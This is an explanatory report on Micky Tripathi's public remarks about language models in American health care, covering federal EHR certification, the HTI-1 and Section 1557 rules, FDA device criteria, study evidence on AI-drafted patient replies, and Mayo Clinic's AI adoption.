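# Micky Tripathi's public remarks on generative AI and large language models in health care

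## Who is Micky Tripathi, and in what roles did he speak about AI?

Micky Tripathi is an American health technology executive and former government official. From January 2021 to January 2025 he was National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, heading ONC, the office within the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that sets federal standards for medical-record software. For roughly the last six months of that term he was also the department's acting chief AI officer. Since May 2025 he has overseen the adoption of AI at the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital system based in Rochester, Minnesota.

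OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost halfway through his term, and American doctors soon began to use similar software at work. Tripathi discussed the technology in Congress, at trade conferences and on podcasts from 2023 to 2025. His views carry some weight because ONC wrote the first nationwide disclosure requirements for AI in certified medical-record software, in a rule known as HTI-1, and because he then joined a hospital system that has to choose, test and pay for such tools.

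### ONC and certification

President George W. Bush created ONC by executive order on 27 April 2004 to help move American medicine off paper. Congress wrote the office into law with the HITECH Act of 2009, according to a Modern Healthcare summary that ONC reposted. The office influences health care mainly through the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which hospitals and doctors keep notes, test results and prescriptions. It does not license or inspect hospitals. A company that sells an EHR can submit it for testing against ONC's criteria, and a product that passes is "certified".

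Certification is voluntary, but most of the market took it up because the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the largest public insurance programmes, paid hospitals and doctors to adopt certified systems. In a 2024 interview with the trade publication Healthcare Dive, Tripathi said that CMS built the incentives and ONC certified the systems to make a "digital floor" on which others could build.

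Hospitals got a standard interface for sharing records, for example, because ONC required their suppliers to build it. Developers of certified EHRs had to let other programs fetch records through the interface, using a data format called FHIR. The requirement took full effect on 31 December 2022, during Tripathi's term. By mid-January, 95% of EHR vendors had certified to it, he told ViVE, a health technology conference in Nashville, according to Healthcare Innovation's *At ViVE, Micky Tripathi Maps Out the Near-Term Future of Interoperability* (2023).

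As a result, a rule about software affects most American hospitals. In his written statement to a House committee on 13 December 2023, Tripathi (2023) wrote that 97% of hospitals and almost 80% of ambulatory practices (offices and clinics that treat people without admitting them) used certified systems. HIT Consultant (2023), a trade site, gave 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians. His speaker's biography, The Conference Board's *Micky Tripathi*, gives 97% and 78%, across more than 500 EHR products.

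Tripathi also told the committee that, for much clinical AI, the EHR supplies a large share of the data developers use to train their models and is where doctors see the results.

Certification has limited reach, though. Tripathi told Healthcare Dive that long-term care, behavioural health and social services providers did not get the incentive payments, so a condition on certified EHRs presumably affects them much less. Certification also applies to the company that makes the software, not to the doctor who uses it.

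### Language models and predictive models

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast amount of text, mostly by repeatedly predicting the next word and adjusting when the prediction is wrong. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. It can write, summarise and answer questions on almost any subject, and ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. In a hospital, an LLM might draft a visit note, summarise a long record in a page, or propose a reply to a patient's message. Generative AI is AI that produces new content, and LLMs are the kind most often discussed in medicine.

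A predictive model has a narrower task, which is to take data about a patient and return a score, a category or a forecast. In his House statement, Tripathi gave the examples of whether an image looks like a tumour, whether a patient is likely to develop a disease, and whether a patient will turn up for the next appointment. He contrasted such models with the fixed rules that medicine has used for decades, such as giving a patient a statin if the cardiovascular risk score is above 15%. A predictive model works out its own weighting from past cases instead of following a rule that a person wrote in advance.

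Predictive models and LLMs are hard to judge by the same standard. If a model predicts that a patient will miss an appointment, the hospital finds out within days or weeks whether it was right. Over ten thousand appointments, the hospital can count how often the model was right and check whether its mistakes fall more heavily on one group of patients. A summary of a forty-page record has no single correct version to compare it with. It can be fluent and almost entirely accurate but still omit the one allergy that matters, or mention one the patient doesn't have, and somebody has to read it against the record to find out. The two categories overlap somewhat, since a hospital can ask an LLM to do a predictive model's job, such as sorting messages into urgent and routine.

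Tripathi usually just said "AI" without specifying which kind, so a warning he gave about it in 2023 may have little to do with chatbots. His House statement is overwhelmingly about predictive models, with only one sentence specifically about generative AI, on market growth. Two days later, at ONC's annual meeting, he talked about racial bias, and his main example was an algorithm that predicted which patients would miss appointments. But when he spoke to Healthcare Dive about summarising a patient's records, he named ChatGPT and Llama, both LLM products. Even in October 2025, most of the 97 internally developed tools in daily use at Mayo were predictive and only "a few" were generative, he said in the Nemours Children's Health podcast *Exploring Mayo Clinic's AI Evolution with Micky Tripathi, PhD, MPP*.

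### His career and offices

Tripathi has a doctorate in political science from MIT and a master's in public policy from Harvard, but no degree in medicine or computer science. He worked early on as an analyst in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, then spent about two decades working on health data, much of it on moving records between organisations' computer systems. ONC's *Micky Tripathi*, his official biography, lists him as founding chief executive of the Indiana Health Information Exchange, a statewide network, and as head of the Massachusetts eHealth Collaborative, a non-profit adviser. He also managed the Argonaut Project, an industry effort to spread FHIR, the data format that ONC later required in certified products. His last job before returning to government was at Arcadia, a health data and software company.

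Tripathi became national coordinator in January 2021. In a conversation at the annual meeting, which the health policy podcast Tradeoffs recorded, he said ONC began looking at algorithms that summer, well before ChatGPT was released, after the health secretary asked what health technology had to do with unequal care.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, which gave federal departments many tasks. Six weeks later, Tripathi told the House committee that Secretary Xavier Becerra had asked him to help coordinate HHS's AI work in addition to his formal role. HHS set up an AI task force under the order. In 2024 Healthcare Dive's interviewer addressed him as co-chair of "the government's health AI task force", and he did not correct the title.

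In July 2024, HHS moved responsibility for technology and AI from its Assistant Secretary for Administration to ONC, according to ONC's *HHS's tech reorganization*. It also gave ONC a second name, the Office of the Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy (ASTP). Tripathi became Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy and acting chief AI officer. His December slide deck, *Sequoia Project Annual Meeting 2024* (Tripathi, 2024), includes an office of the chief AI officer in the new structure.

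According to his Conference Board biography, Tripathi "vetted and approved all AI applications" as chief AI officer. This must mean applications inside HHS, because nobody in the department had the power to approve every AI product in American medicine. Tripathi pointed to a widely used one that needed no federal approval.

Tripathi left HHS in January 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Former HHS leader to steer Mayo’s AI implementation*, and started at Mayo on 12 May. His title is chief AI implementation officer, which some outlets shorten to chief AI officer. Mayo Clinic's *From big ideas to better care* still used the full title in 2026. Some years earlier, he had helped a little with the launch of Mayo Clinic Platform, Mayo's data-sharing arm.

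His change of employer affects how to interpret his remarks. Until January 2025 he spoke for an administration, often about a rule his own office had written. Since then he has spoken for a hospital system that builds AI tools and, by his account in the Nemours podcast, has started to commercialise one for reading pathology slides. His job there is to get such tools into use faster.

### How good the record is

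The House statement is the most reliable text, though it is written in the style of a departmental document. In it, Tripathi refers to HTI-1 as a proposal, but at the hearing he announced that HHS had published the final rule that day, as reported in Medical Economics' *HHS*. The copy on the department's website, *HHS Testimony on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists him as assistant secretary and acting chief AI officer, titles he did not receive until the following year. The congressional copy lists him only as "National Coordinator".

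The Tradeoffs transcript is the best early source for Tripathi's unscripted manner, although the producers edited it for clarity. The webcast archive of ONC (2023) dates the session to Friday 15 December. The Nemours transcript, from a recording made at the HLTH trade fair in Las Vegas, is longer and rougher. At one point in it, Tripathi appears to contrast "misuse" of AI with "misuse". The second word should almost certainly be "missed use", which reverses the meaning, because he goes on to discuss what patients lose when a tool never reaches them.

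Healthcare Dive edited its interview for clarity and length. The interview has no publication date, but the interviewer mentions that HTI-1 became final "late last year", so it dates from 2024.

The Penn conference is a greater loss, since it was entirely about language models. Penn LDI's agenda, *(Re)Writing the Future of Health Care With Generative AI*, lists an hour for Tripathi's keynote and questions. Only a few quoted sentences survive in print, in Penn LDI's own write-up, *The Future Promise and Risk of Generative AI in Clinical Settings*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why MyChart’s AI is unregulated* places the event in October, which suggests 2024, the only year he was acting chief AI officer in that month.

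Press reports need more care. Healthcare Innovation's account of ViVE is from March 2023, not from the 2024 conference. It quotes Tripathi as saying that ChatGPT had been out for a month and a half when it had been out for nearly four months, so either he misspoke or the reporter misheard. ONC's *Excitement & Fear Over AI*, also from the 2023 conference, is a summary of a broadcast interview, not his own words. AIS Health's *ONC Head Touts Interoperability Wins, Poses AI Questions* (2024) covers a Health Affairs event on 22 February 2024. Axios' *AI in health is under-hyped, tech and hospital execs say at Aspen* (2025) covers a June 2025 panel, but its headline credits the view to the executives as a group, so it is weak evidence of what Tripathi in particular thinks.

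Several appearances exist only as recordings. The only item for HIMSS, the big health IT society, is a notice for an undated video of about 19 minutes, Healthcare IT News' *ONC chief on interoperability 2024 roadmap*. It has no transcript, and nothing indicates that it was filmed at the society's annual conference. Tripathi also appeared on The Other 80, a health care podcast. Metacast's *Hard and Soft Powers with Micky Tripathi* (2025) dates the episode to 15 January 2025, but the host recorded it on the eve of the November 2024 election, before Tripathi knew who would run HHS next. EqualAI's *Is AI good for your health?* is an undated podcast from his time as national coordinator.

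There is no known record of anything Tripathi said at ViVE 2024, Reuters Digital Health or Nvidia's AI Summit in Washington. *NVIDIA AI Summit DC* (Cook) announced the summit for 7–9 October, and *US Healthcare System Deploys NVIDIA's Digital Health AI Agents* (Pennic, 2024) covered it that month.

| Date | Venue | Role at the time | Kind of source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 March 2023 | ViVE, Nashville | National coordinator | Press report (Healthcare Innovation) |
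| 13 December 2023 | House Energy and Commerce Committee | National coordinator, helping to coordinate HHS's AI work | Full written statement (Tripathi); press report of the hearing (Medical Economics) |
| 15 December 2023 | ONC annual meeting, Washington | National coordinator | Transcript, edited for clarity (Tradeoffs) |
| 22 February 2024 | Health Affairs event | National coordinator | Press report (AIS Health) |
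| 2024, day unknown | Healthcare Dive | National coordinator and task force co-chair | Edited interview (Healthcare Dive) |
| Undated, on plans for 2024 | HIMSS TV | National coordinator | Video notice only (Healthcare IT News) |
| 2024, unconfirmed | ViVE 2024 | Unconfirmed | No record of remarks |
| Unconfirmed | Reuters Digital Health | Unconfirmed | No record of remarks |
| October 2024 | University of Pennsylvania | Assistant secretary, national coordinator and acting chief AI officer | Organisers' report with short quotations (Penn LDI) |
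| 7–9 October 2024 | NVIDIA AI Summit, Washington | Unconfirmed as a speaker | No record of remarks |
| November 2024, released 15 January 2025 | The Other 80 | Assistant secretary, national coordinator and acting chief AI officer | Audio only (The Other 80) |
| June 2025 | Aspen health festival | Mayo Clinic executive | Press report of a panel (Axios) |
| October 2025 | HLTH, Las Vegas | Mayo Clinic chief AI implementation officer | Full transcript, with errors (Nemours Children's Health) |

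## What did he think language models could do in medicine, and what worried him?

Tripathi often said that a language model could read a patient's whole record and tell the doctor what is in it. He also expected models to take over some paperwork and, once developers had trained them on clinical data, to help with diagnosis. In 2024 he told Healthcare Dive that HHS officials were "big AI optimists" on balance, but that public worry about the technology's speed and safety was "definitely warranted".

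### Summarising records

Tripathi began his argument to Healthcare Dive with a regulation that ONC put into place on 5 April 2021 under the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law. The regulation requires all electronic health information to be available in machine-readable form, and ONC hoped that somebody would later build technology able to process it all. Then ChatGPT "erupts onto the scene", as he put it, and a model could summarize large numbers of records.

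Tripathi quoted an adage that technologists overestimate what they will get in five years and underestimate what they will get in ten, and he thought it fit electronic health records. Doctors had found the records hard to adopt and a burden to use. But without the records, he said, AI might have worked only for "the Mayo Clinics and the Mass Generals of the world", and not for inner-city hospitals or federally qualified health centers, the publicly supported clinics that serve poor areas.

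A small clinic would probably not have digitised decades of paper records just to try a chatbot. But digitised records can still be disorganised, as Tripathi found after he moved to Mayo, one of two hospitals he had used as examples of rich ones. In the October 2025 podcast from Nemours Children's Health, he said that clinic records sit in separate systems and some patients appear twice, so staff have to clean up the data before a vendor's product can work with it. Mayo can pay people to do that. He expected Mayo, Cleveland Clinic and Kaiser to stay ahead, but he also expected a "rising floor" of routine AI elsewhere.

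Mayo has built its own tool for this job, RecordTime, which uses generative AI to extract text from PDFs and handwritten notes so that doctors can make sense of records patients bring from other hospitals. In The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Inside Mayo Clinic’s push to become health care’s AI powerhouse* (2025), Tripathi said he believed the tool had likely saved lives in Mayo's community hospitals by finding details such as allergies deep in patients' files.

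That is plausible, but he did not say how many such cases there were or offer a comparison with doctors working without the tool. A fair test would compare the number of allergies that RecordTime found and doctors would otherwise have missed with the number it left out or made up.

Tripathi told the Nemours podcast that, by a World Economic Forum estimate, about 95% of health care data goes unused after staff first record it, but he qualified the figure with "who knows."

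### Paperwork

Much of what doctors dislike about EHRs, Tripathi told Healthcare Dive, is work that others have piled on top of them: extra documentation, quality measurement, and prior authorization, in which an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. At Nvidia's AI Summit in Washington in October 2024 he described AI as a way of "compressing that administrative time", according to GovCIO Media's *How Agencies Are Tackling AI for Health Care*. (Two trade outlets reported his remarks there, so the summit does belong among his recorded appearances.)

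The best-known product of this kind is the digital scribe, which records a conversation between doctor and patient and turns it into a draft note. Mayo's nurses helped to develop a similar system. They spend more than an hour a day typing up visits, and the system could halve that time, according to a CNN (2026) report that quotes Matthew Callstrom, the doctor who leads Mayo's generative AI programme. This is an estimate about a hospital's own tool, however, and the net time saved also depends on how long nurses spend reading and correcting the drafts.

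In Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter says that scribes are not revolutionising medicine but do solve a real problem for doctors and patients. That is also opinion, though it fits Tripathi's fairly modest claim. Tripathi spoke of saving time and hoped that doctors would spend it on patients, but a hospital could equally fill it with more appointments.

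### Checking drug interactions

Tripathi also told the Nvidia audience that doctors were using AI for clinical questions. He said he had seen a survey in which "something like 60 to 70% of doctors" used foundation models to check for drug interactions. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and LLMs are the most familiar kind.

Tripathi did not name the survey, but it was very probably one by the trade publication Fierce Healthcare and the physician network Sermo. The numbers match, and Sermo dates the Fierce Healthcare article to 7 October 2024, the day before he spoke. More than 60% of respondents used LLMs such as ChatGPT to check drug interactions, according to the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024).

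If that is the survey, he misdescribed it. *The expanding role of AI chatbots in clinical decision-making* (epocrates, 2024) reports a survey of 107 doctors that was open only to those who already used general-purpose LLMs. So "60% of doctors" was roughly 65 chatbot users. If a third of all doctors used chatbots at the time (a made-up figure, for illustration), about 20% of all doctors would have been checking interactions this way. Of the respondents, 97% also said they vetted the answers to some extent.

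Other surveys suggest that AI use among doctors is now common. The figure in the American Medical Association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* covers all kinds of professional use. EMARKETER's *Doctors use search more than AI for drug information* reports a survey by the consultancy Bain & Company, in which 57% of doctors frequently or occasionally asked ChatGPT or another AI tool about drugs. That is close to Tripathi's number, although Bain asked about more than drug interactions. In the same survey, 94% used search engines, and only 3% called AI very impactful in their treatment decisions.

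### Clinical data, and who decides

Tripathi wanted to fine-tune existing language models, meaning train them further, on the vast amounts of clinical data that HHS and other agencies hold. At the summit, he said ChatGPT and Llama are not trained on clinical data, according to Government Executive's *HHS looks to balance use of clinical data in AI with safety*. He hoped fine-tuning would lead to more specific diagnoses, fewer medical errors, and patients who take a more direct part in their care.

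He told Healthcare Dive that in almost all the cases he knew of, AI tools helped "to augment physician decision making, not to replace" it. Evidence at the time supported that approach. Researchers at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston scored a chatbot and human doctors on a scale designed to assess physicians' reasoning. The chatbot's median score was 10 out of 10, compared with 9 for attending physicians and 8 for residents, who are still in training. But the American Hospital Association reported that the chatbot's answers contained incorrect reasoning significantly more often than the residents' did. A chatbot with a high median score is still risky if its users can't tell which answers are bad. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores are a poor guide to current products.

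Some of what Tripathi has described since is harder to call augmentation. He told the Nemours podcast that care would become "agentic, meaning more automated", with software automatically placing the orders and enrolling the patient in a clinical trial once the care team settles on a pathway. At a Mayo research summit in June 2026, he said that some tools do "things that humans literally can't do with the limitations of our senses", according to Mayo Clinic News Network's *Mayo Clinic summit explores the next phase of healthcare AI*. One such model helps doctors detect pancreatic cancer on routine scans before a tumour is visible. Doctors can overrule the model, but because they can't check its result by looking at the scan again, their oversight depends mostly on knowing how often it has been right.

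### "Missed uses"

In late 2024 Tripathi began to warn that patients can be harmed when a helpful AI tool never reaches their doctor, as well as when AI is misused. The Health Podcast Network page for his interview on The Other 80 lists this danger among its topics as "the risk of 'missed uses.'" He explained the idea more fully a year later in the Nemours podcast, where he called it an opportunity cost.

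His example was methotrexate, the standard first drug for rheumatoid arthritis. He said that between 30% and 50% of patients do not respond to it, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. It takes time to find out that the drug isn't working, and its side effects can be bad. Some patients discover only after seven or eight years that they needed something else, when the disease has already done irreversible damage. Mayo has early signs that genetic information might predict who will respond. He said that as a patient he would probably want such a tool even if it were "only 50% good", because doctors now have no way to predict this.

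Whether he is right depends on what "50% good" means. Suppose 40 of 100 patients will not respond to methotrexate. A doctor who gives it to everybody makes the right choice for 60 of them. A test that is right half the time makes the right choice for only 50, and steers some patients away from a drug that would have worked. But a test that identifies half of the non-responders and rarely flags anyone else would be well worth having, because about 20 people would avoid years on the wrong drug. Tripathi did not specify which kind he meant, and he stressed that he wasn't describing what Mayo does with the tool. The tool is a predictive model rather than an LLM, but the same reasoning applies to LLMs.

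Adopting AI also has an opportunity cost. The National Academy of Medicine's *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* argues that money spent on AI that does not improve outcomes is withheld from treatments that do, and that clinicians lose time with patients while they learn systems that change nothing. Both arguments are sound, and choosing between them for a given tool requires evidence that it helps. Without that evidence, a hospital that declines to buy the tool cannot know whether it has missed a benefit or avoided waste.

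### What worried him

At the ViVE conference in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Tripathi said people ought to feel "tremendous fear" as well as excitement, and he mentioned equity, safety and quality, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From ‘transformative’ to ‘tremendous fear’*. He was less specific about LLMs than about older predictive models. His concerns about LLMs in particular were serious errors in summaries and the privacy of public chatbots. When he described opacity, failures in new places and unfair scheduling in detail, he was talking about predictive models. He applied the worry about biased data to AI generally.

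When Tripathi praised LLM summaries to Healthcare Dive, he added that there was still work to do to assure patients that a model would not make "serious mistakes that could actually cause you harm". In the Nemours podcast, he listed hallucination as a form of misuse, along with bias, privacy and security. A hallucination is a statement that a model makes up and presents as fact, but Tripathi did not explain the term or give an example.

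A model can also do harm without inventing anything. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the publisher Wolters Kluwer, asked Microsoft's Copilot how to treat a hypothetical patient with a urinary tract infection and deliberately didn't mention that she was pregnant. Copilot recommended antibiotics that would have put the fetus at risk, according to the American Hospital Association. A careful doctor would have asked about pregnancy first. Tripathi's drug-interaction example is open to the same kind of error, because the model can only check the drugs and conditions that the doctor types in.

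Tripathi told Healthcare Dive that he was not suggesting anyone put records into public ChatGPT, "because there are lots of privacy issues". His main remedy in that interview was for people to know whether a tool protects their data and then decide whether to take the risk. By October 2025, he thought the country would probably need a new law before AI for patients could move faster, and he expected that to be hard in the current politics. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but it does not cover a record once it is on the patient's own phone, so an AI app can then send the data anywhere. He said most people think HIPAA still applies there.

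People with poor insurance or none see doctors less, so they leave fewer and thinner records. A model trained on medical records therefore learns most about people who get good care. "Machines are unfortunately going to pick that up," Tripathi said at the Nvidia summit. In the same talk, he hoped for models tuned on clinical data, but tuning that teaches a model about real patients also exposes it to the bias created by gaps in their care.

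Tripathi thought that, with guardrails, AI could be good for health equity on balance. In the 2023 conversation that Tradeoffs recorded, an audience member asked about influences on health that are hard to measure, such as the effect of racism on Black women's risk of stroke. Tripathi answered that AI could be good at detecting such influences because it can find patterns in doctors' free-text notes that older methods miss.

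In his 2023 House testimony, *Statement of Micky Tripathi, Ph.D., M.P.P*, he listed the "black box" among the risks of predictive models, meaning that buyers know less than developers about what went into a model and how well it performs. According to ONC, he had similarly warned at ViVE against hasty use of generative AI tools that practitioners do not understand well. The worry applies at least as well to LLMs as to predictive models, since a hospital that pays for ChatGPT cannot inspect its training data.

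Tripathi worried that models might fail on patients unlike those they were developed on. He liked to repeat a joke by John Halamka, who runs Mayo Clinic Platform, that Mayo has fantastic algorithms, developed on "a million blond Lutherans in Rochester, Minnesota". A doctor in San Juan, Puerto Rico, has to work out whether they apply there. Tripathi told the Tradeoffs audience that the difference may not matter in many cases, but that the doctor ought to know where the model came from.

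He told the House committee that a well-designed model can lose accuracy even in the hospital it was built for, because patients, doctors' habits or methods of recording data change. Suppose a model has learned that a certain blood test signals severe illness, because doctors used to order it only for the sickest patients. If the hospital starts giving the test to everyone on admission, the unchanged model will flag healthy people as severely ill.

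### The no-show example

The harm he described in most detail came from scheduling rather than medical judgement. A provider organisation in California, which he did not name, was losing money because missed appointments left doctors idle. It used an algorithm to predict which patients would not turn up, then double- or triple-booked their slots.

Double-booking reduces the doctor's idle time but makes some patients wait. Suppose two patients each have a 40% chance of missing an appointment, independently of each other. If the clinic books only one into a slot, the doctor is idle 40% of the time. Booking both cuts that to 16%, the chance that neither shows up, but 36% of the time both show up and one has to wait. A patient who shows up has a 60% chance of finding someone else there for the same slot.

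The people the algorithm picked out often had trouble getting to the clinic. Tripathi described a patient who travels 50 miles in an old car that has broken down twice in six months, finally arrives on time, waits three hours, and perhaps loses a job for being away so long. The organisation discovered the effect (through its own studies, he thought) and quickly shut the system down.

The predictions in this story may have been accurate, in which case a hospital that tested only accuracy would have approved the model. The harm came from how the clinic used the predictions, and it could have used the same list to offer people a lift. Tripathi told the story from memory and named no published study, so its details are uncertain, but accurate predictions could still cause harm in this way even if some of those details are wrong. An LLM could contribute to similar harm if a clinic asked it to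 sort patients' messages by urgency and it ranked people lower for writing poor English. This LLM example is hypothetical, and Tripathi did not give it himself.

### Since he joined Mayo

At Mayo, he has mostly complained that good tools take too long to reach patients. He told the Nemours podcast that more than 270 tools were in the pipeline, besides the 97 internally developed ones in daily use, all of which have human oversight. Those figures exclude tools Mayo buys from Epic, its EHR supplier, and from companies such as Abridge and Ambience. The committees that review research ethics, privacy, risk and security had not kept up. Some projects stalled because nobody could decide whether a question belonged to privacy or security. He was pressing the reviewers to work faster while keeping patient safety in mind.

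Another obstacle is fitting a tool into clinicians' daily work. Early indications are that one Mayo model for reading chest X-rays saves a radiologist 30 to 45 seconds per image, or about 63 to 94 minutes over the 125 images Tripathi gave as a morning's workload. But he said a radiologist with that many images to read will not open a separate program for each one, so the model has to work inside the existing software, and connecting an outside product to Epic or Oracle is hard.

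At the June 2026 summit he compared a new model to a car engine with no chassis, steering wheel or lights. The systems around a model also cost money to maintain. *Mayo AI chief* (Diaz, 2026) reports that Mayo's "chief AI officer" found maintenance costs for clinical AI far higher than expected. The article's summary does not name the speaker. It is probably Tripathi, because some outlets shorten his title that way, but Mayo also has a separate chair of its AI programme. Whoever the speaker was, high maintenance costs would weaken Tripathi's 2024 argument about poorer hospitals, because a clinic that already has an EHR may still be unable to afford the AI's upkeep.

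Tripathi told the Star Tribune that Mayo does not constrain early development but sets guardrails as a tool nears use, and that it vets every algorithm of its own for security and privacy before deployment. In July 2026, MPR News' *Mayo Clinic* page carried a report of a lawsuit by a former Mayo official, who alleges that Mayo demoted and then fired her after she warned that its rush to adopt AI was putting patient care and privacy at risk. The summary of the report does not mention Tripathi.

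## How far did he think existing rules reach?

Tripathi thought that existing federal rules covered parts of medical AI but let some widely used language-model tools reach patients without any approval. He said so most plainly at the University of Pennsylvania's conference on generative AI, which Penn LDI's event listing dates to 10 October 2024. Dan Gorenstein, the journalist who hosts Tradeoffs, asked him about a feature in MyChart, Epic's patient portal. An LLM drafts replies to patients' messages, and doctors can edit the drafts before sending them. Gorenstein cited a New York Times report that 150,000 doctors and assistants at more than 150 health systems used the feature, and asked what federal approval process it had to go through.

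"There isn't really a federal approval process it would have to go through," Tripathi answered, according to Penn LDI. He said this was because the feature does not count as a medical device under the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) definitions, and no rule requires approval for it as part of an EHR.

Tripathi's answer was about approval before release. A tool that needs no approval can still be subject to rules on disclosure or discrimination, so the Becker's headline that called MyChart's AI "unregulated" went further than he did.

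### The study behind the question

Gorenstein also told him that, according to a small study, unedited drafts would pose a risk of severe harm about 7% of the time. Chen, Guevara and colleagues ran that study in 2023 at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and published it in 2024 as *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote 100 short cases of cancer patients with a question about a symptom, and an oncologist edited them for realism. GPT-4 then drafted a reply to each. Six radiation oncologists first answered the questions themselves and later edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send. Each doctor handled 26 cases, and 56 of the cases went to two doctors, for a total of 156 assessments.

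In 11 of the 156 assessments (7.1%), the doctors judged that the draft risked severe harm, and in one that it risked death. Some drafts had two assessors, so the 11 assessments cover between 6 and 11 of the 100 drafts. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or what the patient should do about it.

Gorenstein's figure was accurate, but it comes from a study that tested GPT-4 on its own, not Epic's product, and used invented patients, a single specialty and six doctors. It doesn't measure how often patients were harmed, because a doctor is supposed to read each draft first.

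It is less clear how much protection that reading gives. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160. The edited replies were also much closer in content to the drafts than to the doctors' own replies. With the drafts, agreement between doctors rose from 0.10 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues suspected that doctors were adopting the model's assessment, not just its wording. More agreement helps when the draft is right, but it also means that two doctors may miss the same error.

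Evidence from hospitals is somewhat more reassuring on this point. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots, doctors used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used, so they were not just sending what the AI wrote. Newer models also write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing the source. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5, against 4.27 and 4.39 for systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cao and colleagues measured quality and editing effort, but did not establish that any of the drafts were clinically safe.

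### Is the feature a medical device?

The FDA regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded five kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), lists them as software for administration, healthy living, patient records, storing or displaying data, and some kinds of clinical decision support.

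Epic could argue that drafting replies is administrative work, since it saves typing. But a reply to a patient with a new symptom usually contains medical advice, so the exclusion for decision support matters more. Software has to meet four conditions to qualify for it:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. A feature that works only from messages and written records meets this condition.
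2. It works with medical information of the kind that doctors ordinarily use, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines. The feature probably meets this one too.
3. It supports a professional's decision without giving a specific directive. A draft that sets out options for the doctor might qualify, but one that just tells the patient to wait until Monday is harder to defend.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that the doctor need not rely mainly on the software. That depends on whether the doctor can see what the draft rests on.

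Under the fourth condition, the FDA also considers how urgent the decision is, because people in a hurry tend to rely too much on automated suggestions. Misjudged urgency was the main fault in the harmful drafts in Boston. So Tripathi's statement that the feature is not a device is defensible, but less obvious than he made it sound.

The legal test depends on what the maker intends. Epic can say that it intends a doctor to review every draft, and that counts in its favour even if busy doctors only skim the drafts. Chen and colleagues looked at what doctors did with the drafts, and concluded that LLMs need to be evaluated as rigorously as any other software used as a medical device. That conclusion is about what the rules should require, so it doesn't show that Tripathi misread them.

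The FDA has relaxed its approach since Tripathi spoke, replacing its 2022 guidance with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third condition, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Faruq and Deoras give the example of software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The same policy could presumably cover a drafted reply with one clearly correct piece of advice, if the doctor can check the grounds for it.

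### What certification checks

The second half of Tripathi's answer concerned certification, a programme run by his own office. The final HTI-1 rule (ONC, 2024) requires certified software to be able to support decision tools that use certain kinds of patient data, but it does not prescribe particular tools. Developers must also submit plans and results for real-world testing that demonstrate each type of decision tool in use. Meeting these requirements does not mean that the federal government has found a drafted reply safe to send.

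HTI-1 requires developers to disclose 31 items of information about a tool if it is a predictive decision support intervention (DSI). ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* defines a predictive DSI as "technology that supports decision-making" using models that "derive relationships from training data". The output must result in "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis".

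An LLM can meet the definition despite the word "predictive". It learns from training data, and a draft that advises a patient to come in for an examination contains a recommendation. Whether it "supports decision-making" is easier to dispute, because a developer could call the feature a writing aid for a decision that the doctor has already made. The results from Boston are evidence against that description. But the developer determines whether a given technology meets the definition, and ONC does not assess this.

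HTI-1's reach also depends on who supplies the tool. The rule covers LLMs like ChatGPT only to the extent that a developer of certified software offers them, according to *HHS Finalizes Regulation of Certain AI*, a summary by the law firm Manatt. Suppose one hospital uses the drafting feature in its certified EHR, a second buys a near-identical tool from a separate company, and a doctor at a third pastes messages into ChatGPT. Patients at all three face much the same risk, but only the first hospital's supplier could owe the hospital disclosure under HTI-1.

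ONC had also proposed that certified software let users record how they responded to a decision tool, for instance by accepting or overriding its advice, and let hospitals export the results. Commenters objected that this would make the software harder to use. ONC kept the requirement for "evidence-based" tools but dropped it for predictive DSIs, which are a separate category. A hospital that wants to know how often its doctors send drafts unchanged therefore depends on whatever records the developer chooses to provide.

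### The duty not to discriminate

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, works differently because it bars hospitals, doctors and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, disability or age. HHS proposed in August 2022 to apply this explicitly to clinical algorithms, and finalised the rule in spring 2024. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use traits such as race or sex as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

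Jenny Ma of the department's Office for Civil Rights told the Penn conference that the duty applies "whether you blame it on AI or not". Penn LDI's report gives July 2025 as the date the duty would begin to apply to AI, but the rule's deadline was 1 May 2025.

For drafted replies, Section 1557 is in one respect the broadest of the three bodies of law, since it applies whether Epic, another company or the hospital itself built the tool. The hospital could be liable if drafts told Spanish-speaking patients to wait but told English speakers with the same symptoms to come in. But Section 1557 addresses unequal treatment, so a tool that misjudged urgency equally often for everyone could be dangerous without violating it.

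### Note-taking software

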